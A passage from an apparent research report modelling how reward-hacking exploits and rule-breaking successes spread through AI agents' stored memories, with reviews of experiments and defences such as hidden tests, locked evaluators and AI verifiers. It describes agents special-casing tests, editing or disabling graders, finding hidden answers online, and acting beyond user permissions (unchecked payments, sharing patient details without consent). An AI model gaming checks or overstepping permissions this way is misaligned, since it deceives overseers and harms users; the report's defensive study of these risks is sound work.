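R is the propagation factor, and k is again the number of examples each agent sees. θ₁ is the probability that an attempt produces an exploit when exactly one of the k examples contains one. u₀ is the probability that an attempt passes when none of the examples contains an exploit. O(xₜ²) represents the terms that become negligible when the share is small.

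The theorem assumes that agents draw their examples independently and at random from the previous agent's passing submissions, and may draw the same one twice. An agent's chance of cheating, or of passing honestly, must depend only on how many of its examples contain exploits, and in the same way all along the chain. The theorem also assumes that agents never use an exploit without having seen one, and that they sometimes pass honestly, so u₀ is above zero.

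The proof follows one agent's work. If a small fraction x of the pool contains exploits, the chance of drawing exactly one among k examples is

k·x·(1 − x)^(k−1)

which is close to kx. The chance of drawing two or more is of the order of x², so it can be ignored at first. The agent therefore produces an exploit in about kθ₁x of its attempts. It passes in about u₀ of its attempts, nearly always honestly. Since only passing submissions go on to the next agent, the new exploit share is kθ₁x divided by u₀, which is Rx.

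A small share of exploits shrinks at every step when R is below 1 and grows when R is above 1. When R is exactly 1, the outcome depends on the neglected terms.

Suppose agents see five examples (k = 5) and one exploit among them leads to cheating in 10% of attempts (θ₁ = 0.10). If agents pass honestly 80% of the time, R is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and an exploit share of 1% would fall to about 0.1% after five steps. If they pass honestly only 30% of the time, R is 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67, and the share would rise from 1% to roughly 13% after five steps, as far as the approximation holds.

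The agents in these two cases are equally likely to copy, but they produce fewer honest successes on hard tasks, so exploits make up a larger share of memory, as in the exploit-share formula given earlier. Hard tasks may also raise θ₁, since an agent that can't solve the problem has more reason to copy. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder games, which fits this, though they did not measure copying from examples.

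The formula for R divides by u₀ because only successes are stored. If every attempt were stored, the same calculation would give R = kθ₁, or 0.5 in both cases above. On hard tasks, storing only successes discards most honest work and keeps the exploits. However, agents in experiments by Xiong and colleagues often did worse when they stored every attempt. Honest failures can also encourage cheating. Vaid found that agents cheated 14% of the time when shown six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, compared with 0% when the record was empty.

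### What the threshold leaves out

R describes how exploits spread while they are rare, but a memory that is safe with a few exploits could be unsafe with many, for instance if agents copy only what most of their examples do. Suppose agents see five examples and cheat 90% of the time if at least three contain exploits, but never otherwise. They pass honestly in 50% of attempts when they see fewer than three exploits and in 5% when they see three or more. One exploit among five has no effect, so R is zero. Using the same method as in the proof, an exploit share of 30% would fall to 26% in the next step, but a share of 60% would rise to 76%.

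Vaid's experiments suggest that real agents start repeating exploits before exploits make up most of their memory. The cheating rate of gpt-4.1 was 9% with no accepted exploit in the record, 86% with one and 94% with three. For gpt-5.6-terra the figures were 17%, 58% and 68%. Most of the increase came with the first exploit, so the right thing to study is how agents behave when exploits are a small share of memory. But the figures also violate one of the theorem's assumptions, because some agents cheated with no example in the record.

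Chance can also end the chain, even if R is above 1, because an agent may produce no exploits. Suppose each agent makes 100 attempts and 1% of its examples come from exploits. With the values above, an agent would produce 0.5 exploits on average and would have about a 61% chance of producing none. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that if the growth conditions hold and each agent makes enough attempts, exploits persist over any chosen number of steps with high probability.

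### Testing the formula

To estimate R, the researchers measured θ₁ and u₀ separately. The target model attempted each problem eight times with one exploit and four honest solutions as examples, and eight times with five honest solutions. The researchers did this for two Gemini models, on the full problem set and on each model's hard set, and distinguished exploits with a justifying comment from those without one.

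Every estimate of R was below 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets and for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set, and exploits declined in the corresponding chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was below 1 for exploits without a justification, but comments justifying the exploit were enough on their own to raise the estimate to 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34). In those chains, the exploit share jumped between the second and third agents, as justifications became common.

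Agreement between estimates and chains is useful, but a better test changes one part of the formula and checks the result. Hu and colleagues did this by mixing extra honest solutions into the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, as if the agents had been better programmers. If a fraction π of candidate submissions comes from this extra supply, the factor becomes

R(π) = (1 − π)kθ₁ / [(1 − π)u₀ + π]

With their measured values, this equals 1 when π is about 0.53. That implies that one justified exploit among five examples led to cheating in more than a fifth of attempts.

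The chains behaved roughly as predicted. Exploits spread when no solutions were added and persisted when π was 0.36. They declined when π was 0.53, and at 0.69 none of the three chains passed on any exploits after the third agent. There were only three chains per condition, but the researchers had calculated the threshold from separate measurements.

Honest solutions to the same problem appear to reduce the copying of exploits more than dilution alone would. In another experiment, an agent had to write a final solution from four candidates, one by a source agent and three by clean agents, and it knew which candidates had passed the leaky evaluator. When only the source's candidate had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted an exploit in 23% of cases with the added-file source and 43% with the early-exit source. When at least one clean candidate had also passed, the rate was below 1% for every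 model. A stored honest success may therefore sharply reduce copying when the same problem comes up again, but memory contains no such success for problems that nobody has solved honestly.

### One agent's growing memory

In a chain of agents, each agent's work replaces the previous agent's. An agent's own memory usually keeps its old records, so new records change the share of exploits more slowly. The derivation below is original to this report and uses illustrative numbers.

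Suppose a memory holds n success-labelled records, a small fraction x of which contain exploits, and the agent retrieves k of them at random for each task. By the argument above, the next record contains an exploit with probability Rx. On average, the number of exploits then goes from nx to nx + Rx, while the number of records goes from n to n + 1. The exploit share therefore changes by

(R − 1)x / (n + 1)

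Adding up these changes as the memory grows from n₀ records with share x₀ gives

x ≈ x₀ · (n / n₀)^(R − 1)

The threshold is still R = 1, but the share now changes as a power of the memory's size. With R = 1.67, the share rises 4.6-fold each time the memory grows tenfold. A memory of 100 records would have to grow to about 4,600 to produce the 13-fold rise that took five steps in the chain.

With R = 0.625, the share of exploits falls to 42% of its earlier value when the memory grows tenfold. The number of exploits still rises, because the agent keeps making copies and deletes nothing. A memory with one exploit among 100 records would have about four among 1,000. An exploit can therefore keep spreading while its share falls.

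Early exploits lead to many more exploits than late ones do. With the same R of 0.625, an exploit among the first 10 records would lead to about 75 exploits by the time the memory holds 10,000 records, while one that enters when there are already 1,000 records would lead to about four. These are averages, and individual memories could differ widely, especially while they are small.

A memory with a size limit does not have this inertia. If it deletes a random old record for each new one, a small exploit share grows or shrinks exponentially, as it does in a chain. Each time the memory adds as many records as it holds, the share changes by a factor of e^(R − 1), which is about 1.95 for R = 1.67 and 0.69 for R = 0.625.

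Real agents sometimes find exploits without an example. Let s be the probability that a new success-labelled record contains an exploit when the agent has retrieved none. The next record then contains an exploit with probability of about s + Rx. If R is below 1, the share stops changing when x equals s + Rx, which gives

x = s / (1 − R)

With s = 1% and R = 0.625, the share settles near 2.7%, nearly triple what it would be without copying. With R = 0.9, it settles near 10%, but very slowly, because a tenfold increase in the size of the memory closes only about a fifth of the remaining gap. With R above 1, even a tiny s starts the share growing, and nothing holds it at a low level.

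### Retrieval that favours exploits

These calculations assume that an agent retrieves records at random, which memory systems seldom do. If the agent retrieves records by similarity, each group of related tasks effectively has its own R, so exploits could spread among hard tasks while becoming rarer among easy ones.

A system may also retrieve records with a good history more often, such as those that most often led to success when used. If this makes an exploit w times as likely to be retrieved as an honest record, a rare exploit appears among the agent's examples w times as often as it otherwise would, which multiplies R by w. If R starts at 0.625, a w of 1.6 raises it to the threshold of 1.

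How large w gets depends on how the system ranks records. In the hard tasks above, one exploit among five examples leads to cheating in 10% of attempts, and honest work passes 30% of the time. If the exploit always passes and agents that don't copy it do as well as usual, tasks that use the exploit's record succeed 37% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), compared with 30% for tasks that use only honest records. A system that retrieves records in proportion to these rates has a w of about 1.23, which raises R from 1.67 to 2.06. On easy tasks the rates are 82% and 80%, so R hardly changes. A system that always takes the top-ranked records is riskier, because a small advantage could make it retrieve the exploit every time.

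No experiment has tested this in an agent memory, but Hu and colleagues observed a similar effect when a coordinating agent assigned work. For each problem, the coordinator chose among four coders, one of them a source agent, after seeing their earlier submissions and how often each had passed the leaky evaluator. Several coordinator models chose the source agent more often than they chose a clean version of the same model in its place. Some still did so when the prompt gave no information about the coders' size or cost. The coordinators did not cheat, but they relied on a pass record that exploits had inflated, as a memory that ranks records by past success would.

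### Exploits that nobody planted

Most of the evidence on growth comes from agents that researchers had trained or told to cheat. According to Vaid, a study by Muralimohan and colleagues (2026) of how reward hacking spreads between agents also began by inducing one agent to cheat. Such experiments can measure copying well, but they provide little evidence of how often an exploit would start and grow on its own.

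Vaid's live teams are the clearest case in which it did, since they started with an empty record and filled it themselves. Agents that saw only honest work in the record cheated 4% of the time, compared with 94% for those that saw an accepted exploit. But these tasks are an extreme case of the formula. Every problem had a faulty test, so u₀ was close to zero. Almost every accepted submission was an exploit from the start, so the honest share of accepted work could hardly fall further.

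In Roth and colleagues' ten-game series, the share of recorded games with an exploit also rose once an agent had found the answer file. But the agents kept their whole history, losses as well as wins, so the records were not filtered by success. The sudden switch to refunds in Shao and colleagues' simulation is what one would expect if a memory favours whatever has scored best, but it happened only once.

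The general idea predates these experiments. In 2024, Pan, Jones and colleagues, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, described an agent that retrieves its own earlier tweets to raise engagement, and argued that such feedback leads models to pursue an objective in ways that cause harmful side effects. Something similar has since happened outside a planned experiment on copying. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI agents reused exploits shared by other agents and cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, but considers it unclear how strongly the exploits spread.

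None of these studies tracks how the share of exploits in one agent's memory changes as the memory fills with the agent's own successes. A developer could estimate the risk before that happens by placing one known exploit among honest records in an agent's memory, then comparing how often the agent cheats with how often it passes honestly. The developer would need to measure hard tasks separately, allow the agent its usual number of retries, and use an exploit with the kind of justification that agents write for themselves.

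## Rule-breaking that reaches the right result

In a rule-breaking success, the agent completes the task but breaks a rule set by its instructions or policies. The success label is true, so even a perfect outcome check lets the run into memory. In one run described in *Willful Disobedience*, an airline agent correctly cancelled a customer's duplicate bookings but did not look them up again to confirm. The paper's auditing tool flagged the omission because the plan it had predicted included that step. Unless the airline required the lookup, the agent was careless but broke no rule. An agent more clearly breaks a rule when it changes a payment without a required confirmation, reads a customer's file before verifying who is asking, or treats permission to contact one clinic as permission to contact another.

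Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, a test of web agents in business software, defined a score that separates these runs from clean successes. They call it completion under policy:

CuP = C × 1[V = 0]

C is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. V is the number of policy violations, and the last term is 1 only when V is zero. A rule-breaking success has C = 1 and V above zero, so it scores 0. The usual write rule depends only on C, so the agent still stores the success.

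An outcome check removes rule-breaking only when the violation spoils the result, and many rules guard against problems that seldom occur. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment changes and should confirm each one. The account details are wrong in 2% of cases, and confirming would reveal the error. If the agent skips 300 confirmations, 294 of those payments still reach the right account, so a perfect outcome check rejects only six. If the agent handles the other 700 correctly, about 30% of the stored successes contain a skipped confirmation, almost the same share as among all runs.

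### Trust scores under accurate feedback

Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark, Trust-Memevo, to test what happens to an agent's conduct when the feedback on its answers is accurate. Agents started with an empty memory and worked through harmless tasks: 1,400 science questions, 2,150 maths problems, 500 tool-use tasks and 800 programming problems. After each task, the agent learned only whether its final answer was correct.

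After each stage, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate questions about safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, leaving out topics that did not apply to a field. Each field's test had between 298 questions (tool use) and 946 (science). The trust score is the percentage of responses that met the standard.

The table gives the scores for ReasoningBank, the system that stores strategies, averaged over three runs. The "no memory system" column gives the scores for the same model used alone.

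| Model | Field | No memory system | ReasoningBank, empty memory | ReasoningBank, after all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Science | 73.0 | 80.2 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Maths | 58.6 | 55.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Tool use | 63.8 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Code | 46.5 | 46.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Science | 60.7 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Maths | 69.0 | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool use | 76.8 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
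| GPT-5.2 | Code | 79.5 | 84.6 | 84.4 |

All eight trust scores fell as the memory filled, but only those for GPT-5.2 on tool use and Qwen3-32B on code fell by more than five points. Qwen3-32B on science and GPT-5.2 on code barely changed. ReasoningBank still ended with a higher trust score than the model working alone in four of the eight cases. Its prompts probably explain some of that, since the score was often already higher when the memory was empty.

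Cheng and colleagues define memory misevolution as a decline in trustworthiness while task performance holds steady or improves. The two largest declines in trustworthiness don't fit this definition well. With ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2 got 44.8% of the tool-use tasks right, compared with 48.6% without memory. Qwen3-32B was also slightly less accurate on both sets of programming problems. In these cases, memory seems to have reduced both performance and trustworthiness, so there was no performance gain that a shortcut could explain. Qwen3-32B's maths results fit the definition better, because its accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 35.3% to 78.0% while its trust score fell by about four points.

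Most of the fall in GPT-5.2's tool-use score came from privacy, where compliance dropped from 88.8% to 49.0%. For Qwen3-32B on code, privacy and truthfulness fell, while safety rose from 11.7% to 12.7%. An overall trust score can therefore obscure different changes in privacy, truthfulness and safety.

### Trust notes and credit assignment

TAME, the memory system that Cheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, attaches a usefulness score and a trust note to each stored lesson. The score, Q, starts at 0.5. In the note, a language model describes the lesson's risks in one to three sentences. For a new task, TAME finds lessons from sufficiently similar tasks and retrieves those with the highest Q. The agent reads each lesson together with its note.

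After the task, a language model estimates how much each retrieved lesson contributed to the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. TAME then updates the lesson's usefulness:

new Q = Q + 0.2 × c × (r − Q)

Here c is the lesson's estimated contribution, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lesson with c = 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.58 after a success and falls to 0.42 after a failure. A lesson that made little difference hardly changes. This is called credit assignment, and it divides the credit or blame for a result among the memories that may have caused it.

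Credit assignment would not demote a rule-breaking success, because r still measures only the outcome. If a lesson about skipping confirmations kept leading to correct results, with c = 1 each time, its Q would reach about 0.84 after five uses. TAME would then retrieve it ahead of other lessons. The trust note does not lower Q or block storage, so only the note's wording could restrain the agent. The prompt for writing the note mentions unauthorised access to accounts, but contains no direct question about whether the agent followed its instructions.

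TAME reduced the largest declines in trust scores. With TAME, GPT-5.2's score on tool use fell from 76.2% to 72.8%, much less than with ReasoningBank, and Qwen3-32B's score on code stayed at 52.2%. However, Qwen3-32B finished with a higher score on code, 76.9%, when it used ReasoningBank with an external safety guard, though its accuracy was somewhat lower than with TAME.

It is unclear which part of TAME produced the improvement. The researchers removed the parts in turn, but reported the results only for science, where trust had hardly declined. The final trust score was 80.7% with the full system, 80.7% without the notes, and 80.2% without either the notes or credit assignment. Accuracy on the harder science questions fell from 63.3% to 62.0% when both were missing. The same test on tool use would have been more informative.

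### Other causes of the decline

Cheng and colleagues attribute the declines to shortcuts. Even on harmless tasks, unreliable or unsafe strategies can earn a high reward. The researchers argue that repeatedly storing such strategies could, in the extreme, fill the memory with them. They state this as a mathematical limit, but they report no count of stored shortcuts and did not delete suspected ones to see whether trust recovered.

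As with exploits, the write rule alone does not guarantee that rule-breaking successes will come to dominate memory. Agents must also produce or copy them often enough. In the paper's published example, a model without memory refused a question about online harassment, and the same model with memory answered it. The example does not show which stored strategy, if any, caused the change.

A simpler explanation is that memory makes the prompt longer. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that padding an agent's context with up to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. Length could therefore matter when the memory is very large.

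It does not explain the decline when an agent retrieves only a few items. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build a ReasoningBank memory from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. For comparison, they replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that agents carried out, averaged over five models.

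| Test | No experience | Retrieved experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks | 41 | 53 | 43 |
| Household tasks | 23 | 30 | 23 |

The content of the experience evidently mattered. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to its focus on completing tasks, since it covers how to proceed and rarely when to stop. That focus would also account for why agents refused less often after building a memory on coding tasks, where no stored shortcut was involved. In one test, retrieving more items also made unsafe behaviour more common, although each item was harmless.

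The researchers read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved routine steps, or steps that were harmless in the original task but dangerous in the new one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Those agents could now complete a harmful task that they would previously have failed at, so they had not necessarily become less cautious.

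### When a legitimate permission spreads

An agent can also learn to break rules from a run in which it followed them. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore, as the user wanted, and wrote a note for future sessions.

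The researchers then loaded each note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as a large payment. Every task contained a problem that the agent would have found by asking the user or running a check. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With the notes, this rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, even though every note came from a coding chore.

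Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. One note recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, without limiting this to the current task. But raw transcripts, which kept the original context, also raised the rate of unchecked actions to between 10% and 60%, so accurate notes would reduce the problem but not remove it.

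Notes had a larger effect than transcripts in all eight comparisons for these two models. Condensed lessons had weak effects in earlier tests, perhaps because much of that advice was corrupted or irrelevant, whereas these notes clearly described what the agent's user wanted.

Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that repaired outdated software tests for correct programs. Repairing these tests was the right thing to do, but the agents often recorded a rule to update a test whenever it disagreed with the program. Notes formed this way raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench from 29% to 74%, but hardly affected Claude Fable 5.

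An accurate check of outcomes would probably catch many of the actions taken without confirmation in these experiments, because each task contained a real problem. In ordinary work most payments are fine, so skipping confirmation would usually do no visible damage. The agent would then store those payments as successes, and each one could add to the apparent evidence that confirmation is unnecessary.

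Longer studies also find that violations can accumulate, but they do not isolate a cause. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), agents that stored every lesson improved at first and then got worse, while their violation rate rose steadily as their memory grew. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared agents with and without memory on the same streams of ordinary emails, and those with memory committed more violations. The paper presents this comparison as a check on realism, not as causal evidence.

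### How many true successes are unfit to store

Benchmarks that check both results and conduct give a rough idea of how many correct runs a careful developer would keep out of memory. Levy and colleagues tested three web agents, which completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of completed runs broke a policy. The agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one policy was active, but only 7.1% when five or more were. Those agents are now old, and newer benchmarks are a better guide to current models.

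*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helps a patient get care. The agent deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers, and needs the patient's consent before sharing records. A program checks that each action has permission and supporting evidence, and that it does nothing the case prohibits. Fourteen models made 1,974 runs. Of the 921 that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5, which completed the most cases, and 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

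In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter gave Claude Opus 5 permission to contact the primary care office. The agent later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, which the patient had never authorised it to contact. It gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and cited the earlier consent as authority.

The rule-breaking runs took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for clean runs. When the same model handled the same case both ways, the rule-breaking run was usually longer. This looks more like losing track of a permission during a long task than cutting corners, so a memory system that searched for suspiciously short successes would miss most of these runs.

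In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) found fewer violations in customer-management tasks. Sixteen systems made 2,640 attempts at tasks with explicit prohibitions. They broke a prohibition in 232 attempts and passed every check in 1,764. Even if all 232 had reached the right result, they would make up only 12% of the attempts that did. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 232 must have failed for other reasons. The count covers forbidden actions, misuse of other people's details and changes to protected records, but not skipped or misordered steps.

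Estimates also depend on what counts as a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* found violations in 27% to 78% of successful customer-service runs, depending on the model and the type of service, but many of these were false statements about policies or prices. On airline tasks, at most about 11% of GPT-5's successes involved an action against policy, compared with 15% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 29% for Mistral-Large-3, as calculated from the paper's published breakdown.

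The table compares the main figures, as percentages of runs. The airline row counts every type of violation.

| Tasks | Completed | Completed without a violation | Share of completed runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business web apps, three agents | 24.3 | 15.0 | 38 |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| Patient advocacy, 14 models | 46.7 | 33.8 | 28 |
| Customer management with prohibitions, 16 systems | At most 75.6 | 66.8 | At most 12 |

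A reasonable estimate is that about 10% to 30% of true successes on tasks with explicit rules are unfit to store. The patient-advocacy and customer-management counts are more reliable than the airline figures, because programs produced those counts while a language model judged conduct in the airline runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested several ways of judging policy compliance in customer service, and none matched human labels better than calling every run compliant. The human annotators themselves agreed only 65% to 74% of the time. Reviewing how an agent reached its result before storing the run would face the same difficulty wherever the rules need interpretation.

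The share rises with difficulty, as it does for exploits. In the patient-advocacy cases, 11% of completed runs broke a rule on light cases, 24% on standard ones and 45% on hard ones. An agent that retrieved four successes at random from the hard cases would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one that contained a violation.

None of these benchmarks carried memory from one run to the next, so they don't show what an agent does after retrieving such a record. However, when Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified, rule-abiding route through each case, one model's rate of clean success rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and the other's from 44.0% to 97.2%. Agents that follow a good route this closely would probably also follow a bad one if it were stored in memory as a success. For seven of the hard cases, a memory built from these runs would contain no rule-abiding route, because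 agents broke a rule all 52 times they completed those cases, nearly always by missing the same permission.

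## Whether stricter outcome checks stop the spread

A memory that stores only successes will store an exploit only if the checker labels it a success. If the checker marks every exploit as a failure, none is stored, however readily agents would have copied one. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, read its reasoning or predict how it will use old records.

Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, because agents readily copy accepted exploits. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of systems that build libraries of reusable procedures, describes verification as the selection pressure that determines which procedures enter the library.

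In practice, every available check misses some exploits, and most reject some honest work too.

### Hidden tests

A hidden test covers cases that the agent can't see while it works, so code that special-cases the visible tests should fail it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, holds back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Agents often combined a general method with an exploit, and those programs passed many hidden cases. A short hidden set won't reliably catch such a program. One that gives wrong answers on 5% of inputs has about a 60% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100.

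What the tests cover matters as well as how many there are. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests check each feature of a program separately, while the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. Every frontier agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests, but scores were lower on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps between the two. One submission was a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

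*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing a hidden test does not prove an agent cheated, because its program may just have a bug. This hardly matters for a memory that stores only successes, since neither cheating runs nor buggy ones should be stored.

In a system with memory, hidden tests must stay hidden from later agents too. If an error message quotes a hidden input and the system saves the whole trajectory, the next agent can read that input. Agents may also try to guess what the tests contain. *The Verification Horizon* lists reasoning about hidden tests and graders among the hacking behaviours of coding agents.

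### Protecting the evaluator

Hidden tests achieve little if the agent can edit the program that computes the score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied this problem with agents that built machine-learning models to predict credit risk, classify images or judge the sentiment of a text. Each run started in a fresh workspace with a training script and an evaluation script, and the agent could edit both.

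The researchers tested two protections, separately and together. One locked the evaluator, so that a clean copy outside the workspace computed the score, and the other blocked access to the test data during training. They tried these first against a scripted attacker and then with ordinary agents whose prompt asked them only to improve the score. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each kind of cheating succeeded.

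| Protection | Attacker alters evaluation | Attacker reads test data | Ordinary agent alters evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Locked evaluator | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Test data blocked | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary agents tried to alter the evaluation in half of their runs and never read the test data during training. Locking the evaluator increased their median running time by 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2% to the running time.

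The 50% figure is a poor guide to current agents. Both models were small and are now old, the figure combines results from two agent designs, and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The result for locking is more reliable, because an edit to a local script can't change a score that is computed elsewhere.

Locking the evaluator protects the score but doesn't keep tampering attempts out of memory. An agent can try to change the score by editing the evaluation script, fail, and still train a model good enough to pass. A memory that stores whole trajectories would then include the edit as part of a real success, and a later agent might copy it where the evaluator is unlocked.

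*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes two runs that earned full marks even though the verifier was isolated from the agent. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its submission turned off a check that the verifier relied on, so the verifier accepted an invalid proof while following its normal procedure. In the other, the agent had to group telecom records that referred to the same entity. It found the hidden answers online, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests.

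Zheng and colleagues also examined six standard ways of isolating an evaluation. Running the verifier in a separate environment closed most of the structural routes to cheating. None of the six fixed a success criterion that was too weak, or an evaluation that passed a run when part of the evaluation itself broke.

### A second evaluator

Adding a second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two evaluators passes 10% of exploits and 90% of honest successes, and a run must pass both. If their errors are independent, 1% of exploits and 81% of honest successes get through. If they make the same errors, 10% of exploits and 90% of honest successes get through, the same as with one evaluator.

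The strict evaluator that Hu and colleagues used for auditing is only partly independent of the leaky one. It blocks the three exploits because it does not run the testing tool that they attack, but it uses the same test inputs. During training, the Qwen models sometimes passed it, mainly by special-casing those inputs. A second evaluator should therefore use different inputs as well as different software. Hu and colleagues recommend checking final submissions with an evaluator that does not share the weaknesses of the one that provides the reward.

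Agreement among stored runs is a poor substitute for a second evaluator. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) argues that repeated observations by agents are not independent evidence. Ten runs that copied one exploit would look like ten confirmations that it works. The paper's system checks for this dependence before it stores a claim. The check reduced false entries in internal tests, but outside human reviewers found automatic storage still unreliable when the evidence came from noisy agent records.

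### Replaying a lesson before storing it

A system can also test a lesson before storing it, by having the agent use it on a task whose answer is known. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) does this with tasks the agent has failed. A "teacher" model sees the correct answer and the failed attempt, and writes a short lesson. The system discards any lesson that contains the answer. The agent then retries the same task with only the lesson to help it, and the system stores the lesson if the agent succeeds. The teacher gets up to three attempts, and 88.0% of failed tasks produced a lesson that passed.

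The system later merges related lessons into broader ones. If a merged lesson doesn't work on every task its parts came from, the system narrows or rejects it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score on six sets of reasoning tasks rose from 68.2% without lessons to 87.8% with them. The best competing system reached 73.7%.

Replay appears to have contributed to this gain. On a task about basketball salary rules, the agent got 32 of 45 cases right with the full system and 13 without any lessons. It got 24 right when the researchers stopped testing and refining new lessons, and 22 when they stopped replaying merged ones. They tried these removals on only two sets of tasks and do not report how much results vary between runs.

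Replay can be only as reliable as the checker that judges it. He and Yang tested their method on benchmarks with known answers, and they say their results do not establish that it works without reliable verification. They also warn that a library may preserve or amplify its checkers' errors, and that replay is not a security boundary.

Replay could favour exploits if its checker has a loophole. Suppose a merged lesson must succeed on five earlier tasks. A legitimate lesson that works 80% of the time on each task has about a 33% chance of succeeding on all five, if the results are independent. An exploit that uses a loophole in the shared checker succeeds every time, so the replay test would admit exploits about three times as often as legitimate lessons. Retries would narrow the gap, but replay offers protection only if its checker is harder to exploit than the one that labelled the original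 run.

### Reviewers that read the work

A reviewer that reads the code could detect an exploit that passes every test. Hu and colleagues tested this with the trained Qwen source agent as planner and other models as coders, which could revise their work after a failure. Without review, the coders produced exploits on 2.0% (Claude Opus 5) to 40.9% (Llama-3.3-70B) of problems.

In the self-review test, the coder was prompted to check whether each solution solved the problem or only exploited the grader, and to rewrite it if necessary before submitting it. Exploits became less common for every coder, but most coders still produced some.

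Models can misjudge their own exploits. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly identified the exploits as reward hacks when asked about them in general, but when asked about using one itself, it sometimes said the exploit would prevent reward hacking. Training with the leaky evaluator made this mistake more common.

The researchers then gave a separate model, the verifier, the problem and the submission and had it judge whether the work was correct and legitimate. Verifiers blocked most exploits, but most verifiers accepted exploits more often when they were also told that all automated tests had passed. When told this, they were also generally more likely to accept an exploit from a closed-weight model than from an open-weight one, possibly because the stronger closed models disguise exploits better. A developer who adds an AI verifier should therefore hide the first check's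 result from it, because otherwise the verifier may partly repeat that check's mistake.

In the last version, a rejected submission went back to the planner and coder with the verifier's comments. The planner and coder had four attempts to pass the tests before each review, and the verifier could reject up to four submissions per problem. Hu and colleagues paired thirteen models as coders with the same thirteen as verifiers. Every verifier reduced the share of problems that ended with an accepted exploit, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero across all the coders, even though the verifiers could see that the tests had passed.

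Those near-perfect verifiers also rejected genuine solutions. The researchers confirmed this by manually reviewing every submission that had passed the strict evaluator. Each such rejection keeps a genuine solution out of the agent's memory, so exploits make up a larger share of what is stored.

Reviewers of stored runs also need evidence that the transcript may not contain, such as which files the verifier read or where the final score came from. Without it, they may be unable to judge the run. Zheng and colleagues built a set of 456 human-labelled agent runs and compared two ways of detecting whether an agent had used an available exploit. A detector that read only the transcript was right 36% of the time, while their own system, which also used records from the computers running the evaluation, was right 96% of the time.

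The reviewer's instructions also affect which lessons spread. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI reviewer admits a lesson to memory only if recorded runs support it and it is specific, useful on similar tasks and not redundant. A lesson describing a working exploit could meet all four conditions. The reviewer must also reject lessons that amount to general professional ethics or repeat the agent's existing policy. These rules keep the memory short, but they could exclude a lesson such as "report a faulty test instead of working around it".

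### How a gate changes growth

Any of these checks can act as a gate between a passing run and the memory. Suppose the gate admits a fraction a of exploits and a fraction b of honest successes. In the propagation factor, R = kθ₁ / u₀, the gate multiplies the copies on top by a and the honest successes below by b, so

R with gate = (a × kθ₁) / (b × u₀) = R × a / b

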